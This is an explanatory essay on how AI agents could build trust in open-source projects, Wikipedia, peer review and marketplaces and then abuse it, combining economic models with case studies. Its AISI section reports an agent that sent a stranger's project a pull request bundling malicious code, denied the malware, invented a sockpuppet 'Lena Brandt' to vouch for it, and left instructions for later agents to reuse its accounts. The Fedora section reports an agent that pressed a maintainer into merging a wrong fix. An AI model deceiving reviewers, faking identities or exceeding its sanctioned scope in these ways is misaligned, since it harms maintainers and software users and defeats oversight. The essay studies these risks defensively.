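# How AI agents could build trust in open institutions in order to abuse it

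## How strangers earn trust in open institutions

A reputation-based institution is a community or market that grants permissions or business according to a participant's visible record. Open-source software projects, Wikipedia, scientific peer review and online marketplaces such as eBay all work this way. A stranger earns trust by doing small, useful things where others can see them, and is eventually allowed to do bigger things with less supervision. Some strangers plan from the start to abuse that trust. *ARMS* (Kalu, Okorafor and colleagues, 2025) recounts how one such person became a co-maintainer of the compression tool XZ Utils by making harmless contributions, then added the backdoor that was discovered in March 2024.

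### Why a record can stand in for character

An open project can't interview everyone who sends in a correction to the manual, call their former bosses and ask for a passport, as an employer can, and it would probably lose many of them if it tried. Its members may never hear each other speak. At the Apache Software Foundation, a US non-profit that houses many open-source projects, work runs through mailing lists and voice calls are extremely rare. But members do have a log of what each account has done. They come to trust the persona, meaning the account with its name, history and manner, rather than whoever or whatever operates it.

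*Reputation Systems* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2000) gives the classic explanation of why a log can be enough. People who deal with each other for years have seen how the other side behaves, so they know something about each other's skill and disposition. They also expect to meet again, so cheating now would hurt them later (the political scientist Robert Axelrod called this the "shadow of the future"). Strangers have no shared history and don't expect to meet again, so they are tempted to take the money and vanish. A reputation system restores both the information and the incentive to behave well. A buyer on eBay may never return to the same seller, but every later buyer can read the rating, and the seller knows it.

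Resnick and colleagues argue that a reputation system works only if identities last, somebody collects feedback and passes it on, and people use that feedback when they decide whom to trust. In practice, these conditions are only partly met. Buyers gain nothing by leaving a rating, they hold back bad ones for fear of retaliation, and at many sites a participant with a poor record can register again under another name. Resnick and colleagues concluded that these systems shouldn't work in theory but nonetheless seem to perform reasonably well.

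How much honesty can a good name actually buy? Kido and Ohtsubo (2026), in *Reputation and institutional certification as complementary trust mechanisms*, put a formula to it, using eBay's trade in Pokémon cards. A card's value depends on its condition, which the buyer can't inspect. Suppose a card is worth *V* in good condition and nothing otherwise, and that a share *p* of cards is good. A seller with a bad card who makes no claim about it gets the average price, *pV*. A seller who lies gets the full *V*, but angry feedback follows, and the loss of future business is larger the better the seller's reputation *r* was: call it *kr*. Lying doesn't pay as long as *pV* is more than *V* − *kr*, which rearranges to

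*V* < *kr* / (1 − *p*).

Reputation therefore works like collateral on a loan, covering goods only up to a certain value. With the paper's baseline figures (*k* = 0.5, *p* = 0.3), a seller with a perfect record is believable for cards worth up to about 0.71 in the model's units, and a seller with half that reputation for cards worth up to half as much. For more expensive cards, it makes sense to pay an outside firm to grade them, since a bad card fails inspection no matter who owns it.

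The pattern in 960,029 real listings fits the model. Sellers with strong records relied more on their own descriptions and could charge more for cards they had graded themselves. Paid grading was the norm for expensive cards, and the card value at which it became the norm rose with the seller's reputation. This evidence comes from a market in collectibles, and the model assumes that buyers catch every lie and that the seller wants to keep selling. The only deterrent in the model is *kr*, the future business that a liar would lose, so someone who never wanted that business would lose little by lying.

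Still, the gains from working this way are large. In a market with no records, buyers can't tell good sellers from bad and won't pay full price to anyone, so the good sellers leave. The economist George Akerlof called this the "market for lemons", and feedback scores are an easy way to prevent it. Open source projects also gain volunteers. By the Apache Software Foundation's account, the group behind the original Apache web server gave people direct access to the code once they had earned it with patches and other help, and saw newcomers as people who wanted to help, not as rivals for a position. The foundation says this was possible because no scarce resource was at stake. The number of people with such access grew from 200 to around 3,000. This openness was sensible while newcomers could do little worse than waste someone's time, but it is harder to argue that nothing scarce is at stake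 once banks and hospitals run the code.

### The steps from newcomer to insider

In open source, a maintainer is a person with authority to accept changes into a software project and publish its releases. A pull request is a proposed change that its author submits for a maintainer's approval. The table compares the usual path through an open source project with the paths in the other three settings.

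| Setting | Steps | What the record consists of | What the top step allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open source | First pull request; regular contributor; commit rights; release rights | Accepted changes, bug reports, conduct in public discussions | Publishing the versions that users install |
| Wikipedia | New account; automatic rights; rights that people assign by hand; administrator | Age of the account, public history of edits and discussions | Deleting and protecting pages, blocking accounts, judging the outcome of disputes |
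| Peer review | Reviewer; area chair or guest editor; editor | The person's own publications, past reviews, editors' opinion of them | Choosing reviewers, accepting or rejecting papers |
| Marketplaces | New seller; seller with a feedback history; top-rated seller | Number of ratings, share of them positive, buyers' comments | Selling more, and dearer, goods on the seller's word |

Practices vary a good deal within each row. According to the Apache Software Foundation's *The ASF contributor ladder*, a committee in each project invites active contributors to become committers, who may change the code directly, and the criteria differ greatly between projects. Some projects let committers make a change first and have others review it later, while others ask for a colleague's approval beforehand. Committers who stay active may be invited to join the committee, which votes on every formal release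 and has a private mailing list for matters such as responding to security problems. In a small project, one or two maintainers may hold all of these powers.

Other projects set numerical requirements for their lower roles. The documentation team of Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, requires new members to have at least five substantial pull requests and two sponsors who are reviewers or approvers, among other requirements. Membership is some way below the power to approve anything, but these requirements show that an institution can start to trust people after seeing little of them.

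According to Wikipedia's page on user access levels, an account gains its first extra rights automatically once it is old enough and has made enough edits, and a person with the authority must assign the later ones. Administrators need the trust and confidence of the community, and candidates without considerable experience usually fail, according to Wikipedia's page on administrators. In peer review, much of the record is hidden. Outsiders rarely see who reviewed what, or how well, so an editor looking for a reviewer relies on a private memory of past reviews and on the reputation the person acquired elsewhere. Marketplaces give sellers no authority over other people, and a top-rated seller's power consists of a few thousand strangers' willingness to pay before they receive the goods.

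Freedom from checking increases along every row. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control it. By that definition, a maintainer who examines every line of a first pull request, and can refuse it, barely trusts its author. Trust begins when the maintainer examines less. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper about handing tasks to AI agents, distinguishes reputation, which is a public history, from trust, which is a private threshold that each person who delegates a task sets according to what is at stake. Past that threshold, according to the paper, the delegator can do less monitoring and verification. Maintainers and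 editors are short of time, so this is most of the reason for having a ladder, but it also means that the people with the best records get the least scrutiny.

### Good work and good intent

A record can be evidence that a person is able to do the work or that they mean well. Mayer and colleagues divide meaning well into benevolence, which is wanting to do good to the trusting party, and integrity, which is holding to principles that party finds acceptable. They argue that ability, benevolence and integrity can vary independently. For example, a brilliant mentor may not care what happens to a junior colleague.

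People weigh evidence of skill and evidence of honesty differently, and they seem to be right to. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues review the psychology in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004), drawing on a model by Reeder and Brewer. A single success counts as a reliable sign of competence, because an incompetent person couldn't have managed it, while a single failure counts for little, because competent people have bad days. For honesty, the reverse is true. A single honest act counts for little, because dishonest people also behave honestly when it suits them or when somebody is watching, while a single dishonest act counts as a reliable sign of dishonesty, because honest people are supposed to refrain from such acts whatever the situation.

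Good fixes can be strong evidence that a newcomer is competent without being evidence that the newcomer is honest. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a competent programmer gets nine in ten hard fixes right and an incompetent one gets two in ten. Each correct fix then multiplies the odds that the newcomer is competent by 4.5, and five in a row multiply them by more than 1,800. But if an equally skilled impostor who wants commit rights sends in good fixes at the same rate as an honest contributor, for as long as it takes, even five hundred good fixes don't change the odds that the newcomer is honest.

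That is the extreme case, and real records do filter out some bad intent, because many ill-disposed people are impatient or careless, or can't be bothered to write documentation for six months. A record would be better evidence if it showed somebody passing up a real chance to do harm unobserved. But people on the lower steps of these ladders seldom get such a chance, because others check their work, so an impostor who behaves well there gives up little beyond the effort of doing the work. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. Resnick and colleagues had a similar worry about eBay in 2000, where the total score didn't show whether the praise came from low-value sales.

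Mayer and colleagues propose that judgements of benevolence carry more weight as a relationship develops, because each side sees how the other treats it. This is plausible for two people who share an office, but time is a weaker safeguard on a mailing list, where an impostor can fake friendliness and build up a longer record of it as the acquaintance continues.

Some proposed measures of trust in open source rely on a contributor's history. *DCI* (2026), which proposes an index of how far to trust the outside components a program depends on, describes an earlier approach that judges a new contributor's benevolence by whether they have acted in good faith in the past. In *Decomposing and Measuring Trust in Open-Source Software Supply Chains*, Boughton, Miller and colleagues start from ability, integrity and benevolence and look for behaviour that could indicate them, with a contributor's tenure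 among the candidate measures. Past good faith and tenure are reasonable guides to whether a contributor is careless, but someone planning abuse can acquire both if they are prepared to wait.

Kalu and colleagues propose a reputation score to help maintainers judge pull requests from strangers. They write that maintainers can usually tell whether a change is correct but have much more trouble working out how it affects security, so the score looks at the contributor's security history. It captures expertise and behaviour but not intent, and they concede that no reputation system works against an insider who builds trust deliberately over time. The only mitigating factor they offer is that such attacks are "costly for an adversary".

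### Autonomous agents

An autonomous agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and accounts, with little human direction. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and sets its goal. Agents of late 2026 often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they can use notes on earlier work to continue a project from one day to the next. They write fluent, courteous messages in the style of any mailing list or talk page. They can also work in large teams, and an operator can maintain many personas at once by giving each agent its own account.

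An agent's operator has aims, and the agent may also behave as though it had aims of its own. Tomašev and colleagues think that most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, though they cite controlled experiments in which leading models recognised tests and adjusted their behaviour to them. They also raise the case of a trustworthy agent that faithfully carries out a malicious person's instructions. The distinction between the operator's intent and the agent's may not matter much to a maintainer reading a pull request, since the persona looks the same either way.

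The effort that Kalu and colleagues found reassuring matters more. For a human impostor, it is mostly months or years of competent, unpaid work under a single name, all of it wasted if somebody becomes suspicious too early. An agent's operator is less constrained by time and can run a second persona while the first is still earning its commit rights. The questions are therefore whether one or more autonomous agents could make small legitimate contributions until an open institution trusts them and then use that trust for one harmful act, when this would be worthwhile for an operator, and which reputation systems would withstand agents attempting it at scale.

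## What counts as building trust in order to spend it

The strategy has two halves. Trust accumulation means making legitimate contributions in order to gain standing and later abuse it. Spending a reputation means committing a harmful act that the standing makes possible and that destroys the standing once somebody discovers it. An episode counts as the whole strategy when it meets four conditions:

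1. The participant makes real contributions, of a kind the institution would welcome from anyone.
2. Those contributions earn the participant standing, such as commit rights, a high seller rating or just lighter checking.
3. The participant does something harmful that would have failed, or done far less damage, without that standing.
4. The intention to do something of the kind came before the act, and early enough to be a reason for at least some of the contributions.

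The last condition is met when a plan to abuse trust guides the contributions, whether the operator wrote the plan or the agent arrived at it while pursuing some other goal. Intending the harm just beforehand isn't enough, because almost anyone who does harm on purpose does that. The plan doesn't need a particular target, since an operator might build up a persona first and look for a use for it afterwards. Nor does an AI agent need to have intentions in the way people do. The person who put the backdoor into XZ Utils appears to have met all four conditions.

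### Practices that look similar

Several other ways of abusing a reputation system miss at least one of the conditions.

| Practice | What the participant does | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Whitewashing | Drops an account with a bad record and returns under a new one | Standing: the new account starts with none |
| Sybil attack | Uses many false identities to gain influence in a system that counts identities | Contributions: the influence comes from the number of accounts |
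| Account takeover | Steals or buys a trusted account and uses it | The participant's own contributions: somebody else did the work |
| Bought signals | Pays for fake ratings, followers or GitHub stars (public bookmarks that people read as a sign of popularity) | Contributions |
| CV padding | Contributes in order to impress employers | A harmful act |
| Honest member who turns | Earns standing in good faith and abuses it later | An intention early enough to explain the contributions |

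One attacker can combine several of these, and two people can split the strategy between them. If one person patiently builds up accounts to sell and another buys one and misuses it, they meet all four conditions together, though neither does alone.

Faking standing is much quicker than earning it, and AI agents already have plenty of faked standing. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined ERC-8004, a system in which AI agents on several blockchains collect public feedback. On one blockchain, it flagged 96.3% of the feedback as coming from Sybil identities. On Ethereum, reputations were most inflated for the agents that looked most trustworthy, which customers are most likely to choose. An institution can catch some faked standing by checking where the praise comes from, but that wouldn't help against a participant whose praise is deserved.

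CV padding causes the opposite difficulty, because the work is real. *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV* (Neil, 2026) describes a contributor with almost no activity on GitHub since 2018 who suddenly sent three pull requests correcting spelling and grammar in code comments. The corrections, made by Anthropic's Claude, were right and harmless. Neil closed all three pull requests anyway, having concluded that they had more to do with the contributor's profile than with the project, but concedes that this may have been unreasonable. *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* (TechNadu, 2026) reports that the agent account "Kai Gritun" opened 103 pull requests in two weeks and cited the accepted ones when asking for paid work. This also counts as CV padding unless somebody finds a harmful act, although the early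 months of a real attack could look the same.

An honest member who later turns is the hardest case to distinguish from someone who planned the abuse from the start. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) models a market in which an agent's reputation determines how much business others entrust to it. A better reputation gives the agent more to lose by cheating but also more to take in a single betrayal, so an honest agent can become tempted as it succeeds. The distinction matters to the institution, though perhaps not to the victims, because a planner can look for the place where trust is easiest to gain and exposure is highest. Exposure is the most damage a participant can do with its present standing before anyone can stop it. A member who turns did not choose the institution with this in mind.

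### event-stream, 2018

event-stream was a free JavaScript package with about two million downloads a week from npm, the registry where JavaScript developers get such packages. In September 2018 a new maintainer called right9ctrl added a component to it, and a later version of that component contained code for stealing from users of Copay, a Bitcoin wallet. The thief was after accounts with more than 100 Bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash. According to npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018), Copay confirmed that it had released several versions containing the malicious code.

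*A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident* (Arvanitis, Ntousakis and colleagues, 2022) reports that a stranger approached the package's author, Dominic Tarr, some time between 5 August and 4 September, offered to help, and received full publishing rights. The stranger's harmless commits came afterwards and were minor: updated dependencies, a few examples, a stray space removed, and an edit to the readme. The new component followed on 9 September and its malicious version on 5 October. The incident is often described instead as patient trust-building. In the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's *The event-stream vulnerability*, the newcomer makes a series of meaningful contributions, wins the author's trust and then receives the package.

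Tarr's explanations fit the second order. *Popular NPM Package Compromised* (Tsai, 2018) quotes him as saying that the stranger emailed and asked to maintain the package, "so I gave it to him". In Changelog's *The insider perspective on the event-stream compromise* (2018), Tarr adds that event-stream had seen no new features in five years, that support requests were a nuisance, and that the stranger was the first person to offer to take it on.

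The harmless commits seem to have helped the attacker in one way, by leading Tarr to give up access to event-stream. A couple of weeks after the handover, Tarr was disowning hundreds of old packages, and gave up access to any that already had another active publisher. Event-stream was among them, because the newcomer appeared to be maintaining it properly. When a user raised the alarm in November, Tarr could no longer withdraw the bad version, and believes it would otherwise have been a minor matter. This was luck, since the attacker could hardly have planned on Tarr giving up access.

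The stranger probably intended the attack from the start, since Arvanitis and colleagues say the stranger proposed the new function in the first approach (although another user had suggested the same function in 2015, and Tarr had welcomed it). But event-stream fails the second condition, or very nearly, because Tarr gave the stranger the standing that mattered before they had earned it. This makes it a good example of spending trust but not of accumulating it. An attacker only has to build as much of a record as the institution asks for, and here an email was enough.

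### Fedora, May 2026

Fedora is a free operating system based on Linux. On 27 May 2026 Adam Williamson, who works on Fedora's quality assurance, wrote to its mailing lists about an established contributor whose account seemed to be controlled by an AI agent. The agent had reassigned dozens of bug reports to that account and closed others with confident comments, some of them wrong. It had also proposed code fixes to several projects. When a maintainer of Anaconda, Fedora's installer, objected to an incorrect fix, the agent kept replying with new justifications until the maintainer gave in and merged it. The team later reverted that change, but two related pull requests had already gone out in a release, according to It's FOSS's *An AI Agent Infiltrated Fedora's Bug Tracker and Wreaked Havoc*.

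The same day, the account's holder replied that someone had compromised their credentials. Williamson noticed that the reply didn't read like the holder's earlier emails and set out three possibilities: the holder was telling the truth, the holder had been running the agent all along, or an attacker still controlled the accounts and was writing the replies. Williamson didn't know which was right, and had found nothing that looked outright malicious. Two weeks later, *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* (2026) still described the motive as a mystery.

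On the bug tracker, the agent may have spent trust that someone else had earned. It used an account with a genuine history, and reassigned bugs for about two weeks before anyone stepped in. But the related pull requests came from separate accounts on GitHub, and an Anaconda developer wrote that the submitter had at first looked like "a new eager contributor". The agent got its wrong fix merged by outlasting a busy reviewer, not because reviewers deferred to anyone's record.

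If the account holder is telling the truth, someone took over the account, which usually takes less effort than building a persona. If the holder ran the agent, it looks like carelessness. The incident would be the first half of the strategy only if somebody meant to build on the accepted changes later, and nobody has produced evidence of that. The Anaconda developer worried that preparation for an attack like the one on XZ Utils could have looked much the same.

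The right defence depends on whether an attacker stole a trusted account or earned the trust themselves. In June the discussion on Fedora's developer list turned to two-factor login, which requires a code or a device as well as a password. The Red Hat engineer Daniel Berrangé called it embarrassing that Fedora still accepted passwords alone, two years after the XZ attack had prompted the same debate. Two-factor login makes accounts harder to steal, but it doesn't stop an impostor who has earned commit rights and logs in with their own phone.

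### The AI Security Institute's incident, July 2026

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the capabilities of AI models. In July 2026 it was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent tries to break into. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the exercise consisted of 122 runs with seven models. AISI gave the agents access to the open internet and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block misuse for hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5, used in 43 runs, took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

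Much of this came from one long effort by one Mythos 5 agent. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* reports that the agent couldn't find a way into the simulated network, so it searched GitHub for names connected with the network. It mistook two unrelated developers for part of the exercise because of a shared keyword and an email address. It then opened a pull request that bundled malicious code with what looked like an ordinary bug fix.

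A bystander noticed. Reuters (2026) identified him as Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas who had failed to get more than 20 internships and was looking for projects to help with, to improve his portfolio. Demir warned on the project's page that the change contained malware. The agent denied it, and created a second persona, "Lena Brandt", supposedly an engineer in Germany, to agree that the code was clean. The first account then thanked the second for its "independent verification", according to the extracts that Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, reproduces. Demir began to wonder whether he was accusing an innocent person, but he checked again and stood by the warning, and the maintainer rejected the change. The whole sequence took about a day and a half. (Demir was contributing for the sake of his CV, which is a point in favour of people who do that.)

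This agent faked standing within hours instead of earning it over months. It delivered the fix, its only possibly useful contribution, together with the harm. Lena Brandt was a sockpuppet, an extra account that poses as a separate person, and the agent used her approval in place of the track record its first account lacked. After Demir's warning, the agent also considered continuing under a new identity, which would have been whitewashing.

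An agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. A persona can therefore outlast the run that created it, which would be necessary for a slower attack in which agents build a record over months.

AISI cautions that it saw a small number of events under unusual conditions, found no resulting real-world harm, and can't say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. It also notes that nobody had told the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without exceeding its scope, although some agents misbehaved even with the correct instructions. AISI said it planned to have METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, review the incident independently. An agent can't spend six months fixing bugs in a test that lasts a few days, so the incident is weak evidence about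 whether an agent would be patient enough to do so.

### What an institution can observe

A planner and an honest newcomer do the same things at first, because the planner is imitating the newcomer. Tarr (2018), in *statement on event-stream compromise*, writes that "at the time it looked like someone who was actually trying to help me". If a project published a list of signs of good faith, a planner could read it and imitate them. A maintainer can sensibly ask, as Neil does about the spelling corrections, why anyone would send them and why now, but the sender could be looking for a job.

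Even reading an agent's reasoning may not settle what it intended. AISI had far more evidence than any maintainer would, and still couldn't establish whether the agent knew that its targets were real. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that some of the reasoning suggested it knew and some suggested it believed it was still inside the test. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) concludes from the published prompt that the models found loopholes in the rules and didn't break them. If so, a stranger's project received malware even though the operator wanted no attack and the agent disobeyed no instruction.

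Intentions can also change. An operator can give an agent a new goal between one pull request and the next without changing its name, manner or skill, so a correct judgement of what the persona was for last month may no longer hold today.

A project can check whether a newcomer's standing comes from work or from endorsements, and whether the endorsers have any history of their own. It can look for changes in an account's behaviour. Williamson found that the Fedora account's activity looked legitimate in January and odd from April. A project can also record how thoroughly somebody checked each piece of work. *AgentReputation* (2026) proposes this for AI agents in software development, with separate reputations for separate contexts. Under this scheme, a hundred typo fixes that needed little checking should count for little when their author asks to change security code. The proposal leaves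 open how to measure the strength of a check and how a newcomer gets started.

A project can also work out its exposure without forming any opinion of the person. In late September 2018, anyone could have asked how many people could publish event-stream, how many downloads it had and who could withdraw a bad release. Once Tarr had left, the person who could withdraw a bad release was no longer the one users thought they were trusting.

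## When spending a reputation pays

An operator who plans to abuse trust must put in months of useful work first and benefits only at the end. Economists have studied this kind of trade-off since the 1980s. A maintainer can't use their models to tell whether a particular newcomer is an impostor, but the models do show what an impostor would be waiting for and what would make the wait not worthwhile. The decision-maker in these models is best read as the operator, because an AI agent may carry out a plan without working out whether it is worthwhile.

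### An enemy who tells the truth

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) considers how one person should decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain. In each round, a sender reports information that a receiver needs. The receiver decides whether to act on the report and then learns whether it was true. Some rounds matter much more than others. The sender may be a friend, who wants the same outcome as the receiver, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. The receiver initially assigns probability *p* to the sender being a friend.

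An enemy who dealt with someone only once would have no reason to be helpful. *The Confidence Game* (2026), a paper about people who delegate work to AI, cites an earlier result by Crawford and Sobel that messages between two sides convey less the further apart their aims are, until they convey nothing. Over many rounds, though, an enemy can gain by being helpful at first so that it is believed later.

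Suppose a friend always tells the truth, and an enemy tells it in a given round with probability *t*. After a true report, the receiver's belief that the sender is a friend becomes

*p*′ = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*t*).

If the receiver thinks the sender is equally likely to be a friend or an enemy, and that an enemy would have lied half the time, a true report raises the probability that the sender is a friend to two thirds. If the receiver thinks an enemy would certainly have told the truth too, the probability stays at one half. A false report drops it to zero, since friends don't lie. True reports therefore add to a sender's credibility only in rounds where an enemy might have lied. Even if five hundred good fixes don't make an impostor look more honest, they don't reduce trust, which is enough if people were already willing to give the newcomer a chance.

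A simplified version with two rounds shows when an enemy should wait to lie. The stakes are 1 in the first round and *x* in the second, and the receiver believes any sender who is more likely than not to be a friend. An enemy gains the round's stake by deceiving the receiver and loses the same amount by telling the truth, because the truth helps the receiver, whom the enemy wants to hurt. An enemy who lies in the first round gains 1 and then has no credibility left. An enemy who tells the truth first and lies second gets *x* − 1, which is better whenever *x* is more than 2. If *x* is 10, for example, waiting gains 9 instead of 1. The enemy tells the truth while the stakes are low compared with what credibility will be worth later, and lies when they are high, which Sobel calls cashing in on a reputation.

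*Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) gives an example, based on Kreps and Wilson's classic model, in which the receiver, a board, starts out sceptical. The board fills a post five times, choosing between the same two candidates each time. The safe candidate is always worth 0.5 to the board. The other is worth 1 when following the board's preferred policy and 0 otherwise, and the board thinks there is only a one-in-three chance that this candidate shares its views. If the board were filling the post only once, it would choose the safe candidate.

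Over five rounds, the board can sensibly choose the risky candidate for the first four. A secret dissenter gets 3 points for holding the post and following their own policy, 2 for holding it and following the board's, and 1 for following their own policy out of office. In the equilibrium that Salonen and Wiberg describe, the dissenter behaves well for three rounds, misbehaves with probability one half in the fourth, and always misbehaves in the fifth. The board initially puts the probability that the candidate is loyal at one third, and three good rounds don't change this, because a dissenter would have behaved just as well. A good fourth round raises it to one half. By waiting, the dissenter can expect 10 points in total, compared with 7 for misbehaving from the start.

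The board benefits too. Its expected total is about 4.2, compared with 2.5 if it had always played safe, and Salonen and Wiberg remark that it should be happy not to know which type of candidate it has. An open institution can benefit in the same way, since the bug fixes, tidied articles and prompt deliveries it receives are real. But the board has little to fear from a betrayal, which leaves it only half a point worse off than the safe choice. The harm could be much worse for a project whose next release will run on millions of machines.

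In Sobel's basic model, the enemy can exploit their reputation only once, because the lie gives them away. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends the model to cases where even an honest person's information is unreliable. A false statement may then be an honest mistake, so an opportunist can manipulate a market repeatedly without the public ever being sure. Software has the same problem, because a deliberate security hole can look like an ordinary bug. An attacker who is content with deniable damage may therefore be able to use up a reputation gradually, over several attacks.

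Another difference is that Sobel's receiver knows how much is at stake in each round, while people in open institutions often don't. Dominic Tarr saw event-stream as an old package that generated support requests, but the thief saw it as a way into Bitcoin wallets.

### Why newcomers pay dues

Sobel's enemy has only one identity to lose, but on many websites a person can create a new one in a few minutes. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) study how this affects cooperation. They conclude that newcomers have to accept poor treatment or unpaid work, known as dues, before others trust them.

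In their model, members of a large population meet in random pairs each round. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. If one cheats and the other cooperates, the cheat gets 2 points and the cooperator loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything. After each round, a share *α* of the players leave and newcomers replace them. Everyone can look up the full history of any name, but players can change names freely, and nobody can distinguish a real newcomer from a cheat who has just done so.

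If names were permanent, the players could cooperate almost all the time by cheating anyone who had wrongly cheated in the previous round. When players can change names whenever they like, a cheater can escape this punishment by taking a new one. In theory, the players could still keep everyone honest by agreeing that a single act of cheating will end all cooperation permanently, but then one mistake or one vandal would end cooperation for the whole community.

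The arrangement that survives is to treat newcomers badly. When a veteran in good standing meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates and the veteran sometimes cheats, just often enough that nobody gains by misbehaving and starting again. Suppose a tenth of the players leave each round, so that the average stay is ten rounds. Leaving mistakes aside, veterans then need to collect dues in about 58% of rounds. A veteran who cheats another veteran gains 1 point today. If still around tomorrow (a 90% chance), the cheat returns as a newcomer and in a dues-paying round loses 2 points on meeting a veteran, or 1 on meeting another newcomer, whom a veteran could have exploited. The expected loss is

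0.9 × 0.585 × (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1) ≈ 1,

which cancels the gain. Average payoffs fall from 1 point per round to 1 − *α*/(2 − *α*), or about 0.95. Over a stay worth ten points, each player loses about half a point.

Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium can do significantly better. They assume random pairing, free new names and turnover below 30% per round. They also assume that mistakes or malicious players are rare but never disappear, and that the population is large enough for something to go wrong in practically every round. For any average payoff above 1 − *α*/(2 − *α*), no equilibrium reaches it once the error rate is low enough and the population is large enough relative to that rate.

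The proof rests on two ideas. First, veterans must on average do sufficiently better than newcomers, or somebody will cheat and return as a newcomer. Second, letting veterans cheat newcomers creates that gap with the least loss of total value. Each such act takes 2 points from the newcomer and gives 1 to the veteran, which widens the gap by 3 and reduces the total by only 1. Punishing newcomers only after a round in which somebody misbehaved would be kinder, but in a large population somebody nearly always misbehaves, so one more cheat makes almost no difference to how the community treats newcomers in the next round.

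Dues take many forms outside the model. Friedman and Resnick mention new eBay sellers who accept lower prices, and game-card traders with no reputation who must send their card first. A new contributor's unpaid work on documentation is similar. Friedman and Resnick also find that making newcomers start with low-stakes dealings is less efficient than having them give something of value to the veterans. By that reasoning, a month of useful chores is a better entry requirement than a month of waiting, although the theorem doesn't cover a project's chores directly.

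These dues discourage whitewashing, but they are a poor defense against the long con. Every round in the model has the same stakes, so the dues need only offset a gain of 1 point. If a patient impostor expects a chance to steal 100 points, the dues on returning would have to exceed 100 points to offset that gain. An honest stay is worth only about ten points, so no honest newcomer would accept such dues. An impostor who never means to return also faces dues only once, as part of building the record.

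Charging for a name avoids mistreating newcomers but has a similar problem. Friedman and Resnick give an example in which wealthy players care about money only a hundredth as much as poor ones, so a fee large enough to deter the wealthy keeps the poor out. They prefer to let each person commit to a single pseudonym that can't be replaced. This would stop an attacker from returning for a second attack but wouldn't prevent the first.

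### More to lose and more to steal

In Friedman and Resnick's model, a veteran can do no more damage than anyone else. *Tempting the Agent* instead lets the stakes grow with the record. It models a seller of services, such as an AI agent that handles customers' money. The seller has a reputation level *F*, which measures how good its ratings are, and a maturity *M*, which measures how much evidence supports them. Both range from 0 to 1, and together they determine *v*(*F*, *M*), the amount of business that customers entrust to the seller in each round. Good ratings attract more business when a long record supports them, and neither attracts any business without the other.

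In each round the seller can work honestly for a fee *f* per unit of business. Or it can steal a share *θ* of the business it handles, pay a re-entry cost *K*, and start again from a poor record. The market may also demand a bond, an asset that the seller forfeits if caught misbehaving. Let the bond be *b* per unit of business, and let *a* be what it costs the seller each round to have one unit of money tied up in this way. Leaving aside the cost of doing good work, the payoffs for a single round are

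honest work: (*f* − *ab*)*v*

theft: (*θ* − *b*)*v* − *K*.

Both grow with *v*, and the seller has to count future fees as well when comparing them. Suppose there is no bond, standing changes very slowly, and income one round later is worth *β* times as much as income now. Working honestly forever is then worth *fv*/(1 − *β*), while one theft brings in *θv* before subtracting the re-entry cost. A better reputation makes theft relatively more attractive if *θ* is larger than *f*/(1 − *β*), and strengthens the reason to stay honest if *θ* is smaller.

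Take a fee of 5%, a thief who can steal everything (*θ* = 1), and a discount factor *β* of 0.95. Honest work for ever is worth 0.05*v*/0.05, which is *v*, and so is one theft. It's a tie at every level of reputation, so the choice depends on what happens after the theft. Say a new name would bring in one unit of business per round. That name is worth 1 next round to an owner who works honestly, and therefore 0.95 today. Theft wins if re-entry costs less than 0.95 and loses if it costs more. (In the model a thief always pays the re-entry cost. Someone who could take the money and disappear without paying it would come out exactly even.)

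Small changes in patience break the tie. With a discount factor of 0.99, honest work is worth five times as much as the theft, and with 0.9, half as much. The factor is closer to 1 when customers arrive more often, so a busy seller has more reason to protect its reputation. Sobel's enemy, by contrast, becomes more dangerous the longer they are willing to wait.

Volunteer projects don't fit this model well, because their *f* is close to zero. A maintainer who earns nothing from a package loses no income by betraying its users. Most maintainers are honest anyway, for reasons the model leaves out, such as pride in the work or decency. But fear of losing future fees can't restrain a stranger who has come for the money.

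A bond can supply the missing deterrent. It removes the one-round gain from theft when (*θ* − *b*)*v* − *K* is less than (*f* − *ab*)*v*, which rearranges to

*b* > (*θ* − *f* − *K*/*v*) / (1 − *a*).

The right-hand side increases with *v*, so a bond rate high enough for the busiest seller is high enough for everyone. Suppose a thief can take half the business (*θ* = 0.5), the fee is 5%, tying up money costs 2% per round, re-entry costs 10, and the busiest seller handles 100. The threshold is (0.5 − 0.05 − 0.1)/0.98, or about 36% of activity. With that bond, the busiest seller would make about 4.3 whether it stole or stayed honest. The table shows how the threshold changes with standing.

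| Business handled | Honest fee, no bond | Theft less re-entry cost, no bond | Bond that removes the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | −5 | None needed |
| 25 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 5% |
| 50 | 2.5 | 15 | 26% |
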